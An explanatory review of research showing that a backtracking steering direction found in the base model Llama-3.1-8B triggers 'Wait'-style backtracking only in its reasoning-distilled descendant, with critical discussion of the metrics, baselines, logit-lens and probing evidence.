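# How reasoning finetuning repurposes a backtracking direction already present in the base model

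## Backtracking, reasoning models and steering vectors

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. They tend to backtrack, meaning that they abandon an approach partway through a solution, often with the word "Wait", and try something else. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that triggers backtracking in a reasoning model built from it, but not in Llama-3.1-8B itself.

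Jake Ward, Chuqiao Lin, Constantin Venhoff and Neel Nanda did the work during Nanda's training phase in MATS 8.0, a round of a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. They presented it at the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference. On 23 July 2025, Ward, Lin and colleagues also posted a short version on the forum LessWrong. The workshop's listing still carries an earlier title, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*. Replacing "Mechanisms" with "Representations" improved the title. If the base model already had a mechanism for backtracking, one would expect the right steering vector to trigger it, but none that they tried did. A representation is only information that the model keeps track of and may or may not act on.

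### Base models, reasoning models and two ways to get from one to the other

A base model is trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is one example. A reasoning model is a base model that has been trained further, or finetuned, to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

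One way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning (RL), which DeepSeek-AI used to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program scores each one for a correct final result and for following a set format. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer's weight is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and format is ignored, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That weight applies to every token in the answer, including any "Wait", so a habit that tends to lead to right answers can spread without being rewarded directly. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6%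 to 77.9%. At one point the use of "wait" jumped, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

The other route is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict, token by token, reasoning that a stronger model has written. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, combined RL with supervised training on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces, which DeepSeek collected by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, these models learned from R1's outputs and were not trained with RL.

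DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that Ward and colleagues studied, is one of these students. The LessWrong post introduces backtracking as an emergent behaviour of "RL-finetuned reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1". That description fits R1, but the distilled model was never trained with RL. It learned to write "Wait" from R1's outputs. RL and distillation may well teach different things, so a result about the distilled model may not hold for R1.

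### What a backtrack looks like

Take an invented example. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 6 or by 9, and the model writes:

> There are 16 multiples of 6 and 11 multiples of 9, so the answer is 27. Wait, that counts 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 twice. I should take those five away once. 27 − 5 = 22.

The model had a candidate answer, gave it up and reached another. If it had written "Wait, let me double-check: 16 plus 11 is 27, yes", it would have used the same word without changing course. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates the two uses by whether "wait" comes before or after the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump tends to extend or revise the reasoning, while one after it tends to verify or restate. Counting the word is therefore an easy but imperfect way to count backtracks.

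### Directions and steering

All the Llama and Qwen models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token in the text. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream passes through 32 layers, and its final state determines the prediction of the next token. The vector's value at a particular layer and token is called the activation there.

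Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, have often found that a single direction in this space goes with a recognisable property of the text or of the model's behaviour. They compare two directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity very close to 0, so even a value of 0.5 is a strong resemblance.

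Steering tests how a direction affects the text a model writes. While the model generates text, the experimenter adds a multiple of a vector **v** to the residual stream at a chosen layer, replacing each activation **h** with **h** + α**v**. Because this is an intervention, a reliable change in the text is evidence that the direction has a causal effect, which a correlation alone would not provide.

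The usual way to find a candidate for **v** is the difference of means. Ward and colleagues compute it in two steps. They first average the activations within each example:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\mathbf{h}_{i,t}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of token positions of interest in example $i$, and $\mathbf{h}_{i,t}$ is the activation at the $t$-th of them in the chosen layer. Then they take the mean over the examples with backtracking and subtract the mean over all the examples:

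$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in B}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i$$

$N$ is the number of examples, and $B$ is the set of the $K$ examples that contain backtracking. Averaging first within each example stops an example with many positions from dominating.

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and there were four examples with one position each. The two with backtracking have activations (5, 4) and (7, 4), and the two without have (6, 0) and (4, 2). The backtracking mean is (6, 4) and the mean of all four is (5.5, 2.5), so **v** = (0.5, 1.5). The subtraction removes most of the first coordinate, which was large in all four examples. Steering the mean of the two examples without backtracking, (5, 1), with α = 2 gives (6, 4), the backtracking mean. The factor of 2 is needed because half the examples in the overall mean contain backtracking, so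 **v** is only half the gap between the two groups. When backtracking is rare, **v** is nearly the whole gap. If the same calculation in a second model gave (1, 1), the cosine similarity of the two vectors would be 2/√5, or about 0.89.

The method keeps everything that differs on average. If backtracking tends to come late in a trace, **v** will also encode late position, and the formula doesn't separate the two. Steering with **v** can show that this mixture has an effect, but not which part causes it.

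### Steering backtracking before July 2025

The method had already worked on backtracking a month earlier. In June 2025, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) applied it to three of DeepSeek's distilled models: the same Llama-8B and two Qwen-based models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Venhoff and Nanda co-wrote both papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models answered them, and GPT-4o split the reasoning into passages and labelled each as restating the problem, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. On 100 of the tasks, five distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for five baseline models, most of them instruction-tuned. The distilled models also spent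 a larger share of their sentences on backtracking and on uncertainty.

To get a backtracking vector, Venhoff and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the passages labelled as backtracking, starting one token before each passage, and subtracted the layer's overall mean. They then used gradients to estimate how much adding each layer's vector just before a labelled passage would shift the model's next-token predictions, and picked the layer with the largest estimated effect. They excluded the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly resembled the embeddings of particular tokens. In Llama-8B, they chose layer 12.

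On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced backtracking in all three models. These results depend on GPT-4o's labels, and the paper reports occasional false positives and false negatives. The backtracking vector also had a moderate positive cosine similarity with the vector for expressing uncertainty. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) later explored this connection by steering with a confidence direction.

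Venhoff and colleagues took every activation from a finetuned model, so their experiment could not show whether finetuning created the direction or the base model already had it. They also averaged over the backtracking passage itself, where "Wait" is often among the first tokens, so their vector might capture writing "Wait" more than whatever leads up to it. Ward and colleagues instead took activations from the base model, at tokens before the passage. Venhoff and colleagues also left open whether their results would carry over to models trained by RL, and using another distilled model did not answer that question.

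### Does backtracking make answers better?

Ward and colleagues motivate their work by claiming that backtracking "accounts for a substantial fraction of the accuracy gap" between base models and reasoning models. Ward, Lin and Nanda repeat the claim on their workshop poster. The paper cites *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) for this claim, but *s1* measured something different.

The *s1* experiment finetuned an instruction-tuned Qwen model, rather than a base model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Whenever the finetuned model was about to stop reasoning, the experimenters could suppress the stop and append "Wait" to make it continue. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the starting model solved 8 (26.7%), the finetuned model 15 (50.0%), and the finetuned model with forced "Wait" 17 (56.7%). Finetuning therefore added seven correct answers, and forced continuation added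 two more. Backtracking learned from the traces may have contributed to the seven, but Muennighoff and colleagues plotted accuracy against reasoning length and did not count backtracks, so their results don't show how much it contributed. When they drew samples until one came out at a given length, the longer samples were more often wrong.

The citation therefore supports little more than the view that a model can gain from reasoning for longer. The steering result does not depend on the premise, since Ward and colleagues measured how often the steered model wrote backtracking words, not whether its answers improved. But the premise is a large part of the reason to care about the result, and evidence from 2026 makes its simple form look weaker.

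Even forcing a model to continue with "Wait" does not always help. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (November 2026) tried it on a Qwen3.5-4B model after RL training that had cut off every answer at about 4,000 tokens. They deleted the model's final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times, with room for 64,000 tokens. Its AIME accuracy did not change, although the same model had scored about 30 points higher with the same allowance before this training. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on a science benchmark and 5.0 on a coding benchmark. Training under a tight cap is an unusual case, because the model got no reward when it ran over, so this limits the *s1* result without contradicting it.

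*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) makes a broader comparison, using GPT-4o to annotate 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models. One of the annotated behaviors is self-correction, defined as revising an earlier step or claim, which is close to backtracking. It appeared in roughly 21–55% of reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of comparison models' responses. In language-only models, responses with self-correction were correct 12.4 percentage points more often than responses without it. The difference for well-calibrated confidence was much larger, at 79.6 points, but reasoning models showed such confidence about as often as comparison models did.

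The 12.4-point advantage is probably an underestimate of the benefit of self-correction, because a hard question produces both more errors to correct and more wrong answers. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight answers by one small reasoning model to the same question, the advantage grew to about 27 points, and among traces with at least one detected mistake, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in a right answer. In a series of vision-language models on one mathematics benchmark, however, the advantage shrank from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. These results are all correlations, but they fit the idea that backtracking is useful once something has gone wrong, which is also when a model is less likely to end up right.

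The timing of backtracking seems to matter as much as whether it happens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, scored the steps of 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, at a low-to-middling severity threshold, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, 4–5% of steps were backtracks in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more than twice as many clusters of backtracks. A trace that is still backtracking near the end is therefore more likely to be wrong, but these averages mix easy problems with hard ones, so they do not show that late backtracking causes failure.

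d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, are more sceptical. Across more than a million traces they found that changes of strategy in mid-reasoning were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. Yet when they triggered such changes themselves, at moments when the model's predictions were highly uncertain, accuracy reliably went up.

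The strongest evidence in favour of backtracking comes from a model that reasons in its internal vectors without writing the steps down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer option the model favoured at each step. In 32% of cases it settled on one option and then switched to another, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, it dropped the wrong option that was closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This looks like real repair, in which the model replaces a superficial match with a better answer. However, switching options on a multiple-choice question is a much smaller step than abandoning half a page of algebra. This model also can't write "Wait" out of habit, because it doesn't write its steps down, so the result may not apply to models that do.

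## How the direction was extracted and what it does in each model

### From reasoning traces to a vector

Ward and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 300 prompts in ten categories. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each sentence of the answers as backtracking or not. On LessWrong, they attribute the answers to the full DeepSeek-R1, but the paper's appendix twice names the distilled model, which is probably the one they used.

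They then ran the finished traces through both the reasoning model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. A language model computes an activation for every token it processes, whether or not it wrote the text. The base model's activations therefore show what it computes from these traces, even though it would be unlikely to write them. From each model, Ward and colleagues took the residual stream at layer 10 over a few tokens before each backtracking sentence and computed the difference of means. This gave them a base-derived vector and a reasoning-derived vector, each a list of 4,096 numbers. The text and positions were the same for both, so the vectors differ only because finetuning changed the model's weights.

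Unlike the method of Venhoff and colleagues, this one uses base-model activations and an earlier window of tokens. The paper places the window between 13 and 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, while the LessWrong post describes five tokens starting 12 before it. The one-token difference may only reflect two ways of counting.

The window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. In the trace "So that makes 27 such numbers in total below one hundred. Wait, …", the five-token window covers "So that makes 27 such" if each word and the full stop count as one token. A transformer's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so neither model has reached "Wait" at this point, and the vector can't simply record its presence. The vector could still reflect a plan to write "Wait" soon, or some feature of the text that tends to come before it, such as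 a newly stated result.

### Choosing the window and the layer

To find the window, Ward and colleagues computed reasoning-derived vectors at a range of offsets, steered the reasoning model with each one at several strengths and counted backtracking words. Vectors from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence worked best, outperforming those with no offset. They also computed both kinds of vector at each of the 32 layers, and in the reasoning model both worked best around layer 10. This agrees fairly well with Venhoff and colleagues, who had chosen layer 12 of the same model by a different method.

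Trying many settings and keeping the best one tends to exaggerate an effect. The search for the window used only reasoning-derived vectors, so it did not favour the base-derived vector. However, the chosen settings may understate any effect in the base model. Both searches measured backtracking in the reasoning model, and Ward and colleagues report no search for a window or layer that might have worked better in the base model.

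### Two vectors in two models

In the reasoning model, the base-derived vector reliably increased the share of backtracking words, about as well as the reasoning-derived vector did. Neither vector had this effect in the base model, which "never backtracks" according to the workshop poster by Ward and colleagues.

Both vectors induce backtracking in the reasoning model, so faulty extraction cannot explain why they fail in the base model. The models must differ in how they process the added vector. Steering at layer 10 changes the input to the later layers, and only the finetuned versions of those layers turn the change into "Wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that both models represent the same thing but only the reasoning model uses it to start backtracking.

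Steering along the direction makes the reasoning model backtrack at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

### What a cosine similarity of 0.74 means

The base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that both capture the same representation, and they call the vectors "nearly identical" in their LessWrong post.

The base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors have a cosine of 0.74, which corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. "Nearly identical" is too strong a description, because a base-derived vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.74 along the reasoning-derived direction and one of length 0.67 at right angles to it. But the overlap is far larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

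Random directions are a very weak baseline, though. Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, and both models read the same text, so almost any direction computed this way should be somewhat similar in the two models, whether or not it has anything to do with backtracking. A better comparison would be the base-to-reasoning similarity for other behaviours. Ward and colleagues had labels for deduction and for setting up the problem, and used vectors for both as baselines, but they don't report this similarity for either. Without it, we can't tell whether 0.74 is unusually high, ordinary or low for this pair of models.

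Research on other kinds of finetuning shows that a direction often stays similar after finetuning, but not always. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two finetuned versions, including Meta's Instruct model. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was highly similar in all three models. Using the base model's truth direction to flip the finetuned models' true-or-false answers worked almost exactly as well as using their own. But the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, had very low similarity between the base model and the finetuned versions.

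Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also found that finetuning moves the refusal direction away from the base model's. This happened with all three methods they used to train Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests. Training on written-out reasoning also produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods. So a similarity of 0.74 after training on reasoning traces was not guaranteed, though it is hard to judge how high that value is.

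Steering does not always carry over to the distilled Llama model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases such as base-rate neglect controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a reasoning-distilled sibling. One of their pairs was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both models descend from the same base model, so this is not quite the same as transfer from a base model to its descendant, but it makes the success of the base-derived backtracking vector look less automatic.

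### Counting "Wait"

All the steering results rest on a simple count. Ward and colleagues define their metric as the share of words in a trace that belong to a set of backtracking keywords:

$$b = \frac{\text{number of keywords in the trace}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

A 500-word trace with ten keywords scores 0.02. The definition uses "wait" and "hmm" as keywords, the validation uses only "wait", and the poster also lists "but". "But" is an ordinary word in any argument, so including it makes the metric a less specific measure of backtracking.

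Ward and colleagues checked the metric against GPT-4o's sentence-by-sentence labels on answers to 300 questions about basic logic, geometry and probability. Precision is the share of sentences containing "wait" that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking. Recall is the share of GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that contain "wait". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

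| Steering strength | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 63.4% | 64.9% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

The paper describes F1 scores as "above 60% at intermediate steering strengths", but in its table F1 is above 60% only without steering and at strength 4. The keyword metric is least reliable under strong steering, since at strengths 8 and 12 more than half of the keyword hits did not match GPT-4o's labels.

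This weakens the steering result but does not overturn it. Backtracking makes up fewer than 2% of sentences on average, so even a precision of 48% is far better than picking sentences at random. If steering at strength 8 produced ten times as many sentences with "wait", the number that GPT-4o also classified as backtracking would still rise about 7.6-fold despite the fall in precision (10 × 48.1/63.4).

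GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect. When Ward and colleagues read the sentences, they judged about 83% of the keyword hits to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o had put some backtracking sentences in other categories, such as expressing uncertainty. The 83% figure suggests that the keyword is fairly precise, but it doesn't measure how much backtracking the keyword misses, and they don't report the number of sentences they read or the steering strength. GPT-4o's mistakes also affect the vector, since its labels determined which sentences counted as backtracking. Missed cases would probably make the vector slightly noisier, but it is hard to see how they could create a steering effect.

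A longer keyword list can work well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes a detector that looks for "wait" and words such as "mistake", "incorrect" and "recalculate". The paper reports that 94% of 100 random matches, checked by hand, were judged to be genuine self-correction or recalculation. That criterion is broader than backtracking, because a model can recalculate without abandoning its earlier reasoning.

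A rise in the number of backtracking words, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", does not show that steering made the model backtrack more often. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* examined three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on five benchmarks. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though it made about six to ten proposals on average across all traces. A backtracking word immediately followed a proposal in the middle of a trace at least half the time. Many of these words must therefore introduce another check of an answer that the model keeps. Some of those cases may still be backtracking, because a model can drop a method and reach the same answer by another route.

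### Baselines and the effect of noise

Adding any large vector to a model's activations may disturb its writing. Ward and colleagues therefore compared the base-derived vector with five other ways of changing the reasoning model's activations:

- adding the mean activation;
- adding random Gaussian noise;
- adding a scaled copy of each activation to itself, which makes it larger without changing its direction;
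- adding a vector computed from tokens labelled as deduction;
- adding a vector computed from tokens where the model sets up the problem.

The backtracking vector increased the use of "Wait" much more than any of the baselines did. The last two baselines are the most informative comparisons, because they come from labelled reasoning in much the same way as the backtracking vector and differ from it mainly in the behaviour they represent. However, Ward and colleagues do not describe matching the sizes of the different perturbations, and a baseline that disturbs the model less would be easier to beat.

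The noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, and Ward and colleagues observed informally that the text stayed coherent and the model seemed more inclined to backtrack. They call the effect "non-trivial" in the paper, and in the post they call it small compared with the vector's. They don't explain why random noise, which has no particular connection with backtracking, would have this effect.

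In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered instruction-tuned models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was answering a question about probability while being steered with a direction for human body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering across the models they tested.

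The choice of direction hardly mattered, since the rate was 3.6% when McKenzie and colleagues also made steering vectors from random Wikipedia articles. They then copied the beginnings of off-topic responses into the same model with steering turned off. The model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in a matched comparison with steering. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to trigger a restart.

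Noise might work on the reasoning model in the same way. It would cause a slip or an odd turn in the text, and the model would then write "Wait" in response, as it learned to do from thousands of traces. This would also fit the lack of backtracking in the base model, which has not had that training. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered in fewer than 1% of steered responses. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction made restarts more frequent but no more likely to succeed.

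If this reading is right, part of the backtracking vector's effect could also come from mistakes that steering causes. Mistakes probably don't explain all of it, since the other baselines also disturb the model and had much less effect. One test, which Ward and colleagues don't report, would be to give the unsteered reasoning model the text that the steered model writes just before each extra "Wait". If "Wait" were just as likely without steering, the text would account for most of the effect.

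### Does the direction cause ordinary backtracking?

Ward and colleagues argue that taking the vector from earlier positions "suggests that these directions are causally relevant" to the decision to backtrack, but the earlier position alone doesn't show this. The start of the sentence before a backtrack may differ from other text because the model has just stated a result or because the trace is already long. Those differences could predict a backtrack without causing it. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about their own data, where some internal features became active before a restart.

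The steering experiment gives much better evidence of causation, but it differs from what happens in an ordinary trace. Steering adds the vector constantly while the model generates text, whereas the vector was extracted from a short window before each backtrack. Adding it at that strength may also take the activations outside their usual range. The experiment shows that the direction can cause backtracking, but not how often it does so without steering.

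Later work supports the broader idea that a model's internal state before "wait" matters. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, identified features that raise or lower the probability of "wait" and intervened on them. Many of the features affected the reasoning that followed, and different features led to different patterns, including starting again from the beginning, recalling prior knowledge and double-checking. Nanda is also an author of that paper.

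Adding the direction to the reasoning model's activations cannot show whether the model needs it to backtrack, because a model may produce the same behaviour in several ways. In refusal experiments by Du and colleagues, adding the base model's refusal direction to a finetuned Llama model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. But the model refused 99% of harmful requests both before and after they removed that direction from its activations, so it did not need the direction to refuse, even though adding the direction caused refusals.

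Ward and colleagues do not report a test of whether subtracting or removing the base-derived vector reduces backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues reduced backtracking by subtracting a vector, but they derived theirs from the reasoning model's own activations.

### Is the base model a fair test?

The claim that finetuning repurposed the direction depends on the failure of Ward and colleagues to steer the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, into backtracking. Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that this failure is not simply because base models respond badly to steering. When they added the same model's own refusal direction to its activations, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 59%.

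But the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests without steering. It probably backtracks with "Wait" or "Hmm", as a reasoning model does, much less often. If steering raised the probability of "Wait" fiftyfold from one in a million, the word would still almost never appear, so counting words in the generated text would not reveal the change.

A model may also be able to correct itself but rarely start doing so. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared several reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on tasks that require recovering from an error. The paper calls the counterparts "base models", but they are chat models and have had much more training than Llama-3.1-8B. Appending "Wait" raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, and that of Qwen3-14B without reasoning from 12% to 87%. These models could therefore correct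 many errors once the word was there. It is less clear whether the same holds for a model trained only to predict text, but the results show how much of a model's ability to correct errors a test can miss if it only counts cases where the model writes "Wait" unprompted.

A more sensitive test would give the base model part of a reasoning trace, up to a point where a backtrack is plausible, and measure how steering changes the probability of "Wait" as the next word. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* uses a similar measure, but only on reasoning models. If steering did not change this probability in Llama-3.1-8B, there would be a much stronger case that finetuning created the link between the direction and backtracking. If the probability rose sharply from near zero, finetuning might have done little more than make an existing response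 common enough to see.

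## What the direction represents

Steering with the base-derived vector can make the reasoning model write "Wait", but this doesn't show what the vector represents. It might encode the word itself, something about the state of the argument, or a mixture of things that tend to come before backtracking.

### Does the vector just promote the word "Wait"?

A vector added to the residual stream at layer 10 stays there until the end, where the model multiplies the stream by its output matrix to score every token. If the vector aligns with the matrix's row for "Wait", it raises that word's score directly, without further processing by later layers. In that case, the vector would represent little more than the word.

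Ward and colleagues tested this explanation with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an internal vector as if that vector were already at the final layer. They gave each steering vector **v** a backtracking score:

$$s(\mathbf{v}) = (W_U\mathbf{v})\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_1}, \qquad a_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if token } i \text{ is a backtracking word}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

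$W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. $W_U\mathbf{v}$ lists how much **v** adds to each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The list **a** marks the backtracking words, and $\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$ is the number of them, so $s(\mathbf{v})$ is the average amount that **v** adds to a backtracking word's logit. Suppose the vocabulary were only "Wait", "But", "the" and "so", and **v** added 0.2, −0.1, 1.5 and 0.3 to their logits. With "Wait" and "But" as the backtracking words, $s(\mathbf{v})$ would be (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05, meaning that **v** barely raises their logits on average.

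Ward and colleagues used the output matrices of both models to score how strongly base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors from every layer promote backtracking words. The layer-10 base-derived vector had no significant positive score, although it was good at making the reasoning model backtrack. Vectors from later layers did promote these words, but they steered less well. A direct boost to words like "Wait" therefore can't explain why the layer-10 vector works.

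The score is a little crude. The word list for this test covers every token that contains "wait" or "but", which, read literally, includes "button" and "attribute". These irrelevant tokens would dilute the average. The formula also doesn't correct for the length of **v**, and activations usually grow from layer to layer, so some of the rise in later layers may only reflect longer vectors. Still, the score can detect a push towards backtracking words, since it did so in the later layers.

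The test does not rule out an indirect effect, in which later layers respond to the vector by making "Wait" more likely. There must be such an effect, because steering makes the reasoning model write the word more often. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) describes one in models trained in the style of R1. Words such as "Wait" become steadily more likely through the last layers until the model writes one. Disturbing an earlier stage shifted probability in the middle layers from words that mark a turning point to words that sum up, and "Wait" then became less likely in the last layers.

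Ward and colleagues conclude that their vector captures "a more abstract concept", but their logit lens result doesn't establish this. The result fits a direction meaning "this approach isn't working", but it also fits an internal code for "write 'Wait' soon" that later layers have to translate. The base model could have such a code even though it doesn't backtrack itself, because the traces it was given were full of "Wait", and a model trained to predict text should predict more after the first few.

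### When the direction is active

Another way to find out what a direction means is to use it as a probe, by measuring how strongly it is present at each token of ordinary text. Ward and colleagues subtracted the mean activation from each layer-10 activation and projected the result onto the base-derived vector:

$$p_t = \frac{(\mathbf{h}_t - \bar{\mathbf{h}})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example of the difference of means, the two activations with backtracking have projections of about 1.3 and 1.9, and the two without have −0.9 and −2.2, so a probe would separate them perfectly.

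The real vector tracked backtracking much less well. In the traces that Ward and colleagues examined, the direction was active across much of the text, sometimes where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. These were case studies, and Ward and colleagues give no error rates or correlation.

The paper's published example is a trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube. It colours every token that has a positive projection, which may make the direction look more widespread than it is. Subtracting the mean makes projections onto any direction average zero, so a large share of tokens will usually have positive projections whatever the direction represents. The example does count against the direction being a switch that stays off until just before a backtrack, because the projection would then be strongly positive at a few tokens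 and slightly negative everywhere else.

The same trace contains a backtrack that doesn't begin with "Wait". The model first drops its method with "Alternatively, maybe it's easier to think about the cube's net", and later writes "wait, another approach". Both are changes of approach, but someone looking only for "Wait" would count the direction's activity before "Alternatively" as a false alarm.

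Backtracking is also so rare that even an informative direction would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of sentences come before a backtrack, and their average projection onto the direction is two standard deviations above that of other sentences. A threshold halfway between the two averages would catch 84% of the backtracks, but only about 10% of the flagged sentences would come before a backtrack.

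The direction must carry some information about backtracking. Over the examples used to compute a difference-of-means vector, the average projection with backtracking equals the vector's length. In the two-dimensional example, the average of 1.3 and 1.9 is about 1.6. The probing result therefore means that projections with and without backtracking overlap heavily, even though they are related to backtracking.

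### One signal or several

Ward and colleagues suggest that their direction is one of several heuristics that the reasoning model combines when it backtracks. Suppose a model backtracks when the direction's strength and two other signals add up to more than 3. If the direction's strength is 1 and the other signals are 0.5 each, the model doesn't backtrack even though the direction is present. If the direction's strength is 0 and the other signals are 2 each, the model backtracks without it. This would account for both kinds of mismatch in the probing result.

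Ward and colleagues also cite the failure of steering at small strengths as evidence that backtracking depends on several signals. In the example with signals of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an experimenter who controls only the first signal must add more than 1 to it before the model backtracks. But a single signal with a high threshold would behave the same way, so this is only weak evidence for several. A better test would be to find a second direction and check whether adding small amounts of both triggers backtracking when neither does alone. Ward and colleagues left this for future work.

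The paper contrasts backtracking with refusal, for which Arditi, Nanda and others had reported a single direction in 2024. Removing that direction made chat models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Newer work weakens this contrast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining a request that is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering with any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused about 30–50% of the time in the categories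 unrelated to safety.

Refusal seems to have several components, but steering does not reveal this because many different directions produce the same outward behaviour. The same could be true of backtracking.

### Uncertainty as a candidate

The direction may represent uncertainty. Tracking how sure a writer sounds would help a base model predict text, because a hesitant passage continues differently from a confident one. Reasoning training could then have taught the model to respond to uncertainty by changing course. In their LessWrong post, Ward, Lin and colleagues call their investigations of this idea "inconclusive". They don't describe the tests, and they are not sure that the direction has a single meaning.

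Earlier work by Venhoff and colleagues gave the idea some support, since their vectors for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty overlapped moderately. But they concluded from steering experiments that the two are "fundamentally different mechanisms". Their evidence for this is thin, because they measured how well each vector controlled its own target behaviour and did not report whether the uncertainty vector also changed backtracking.

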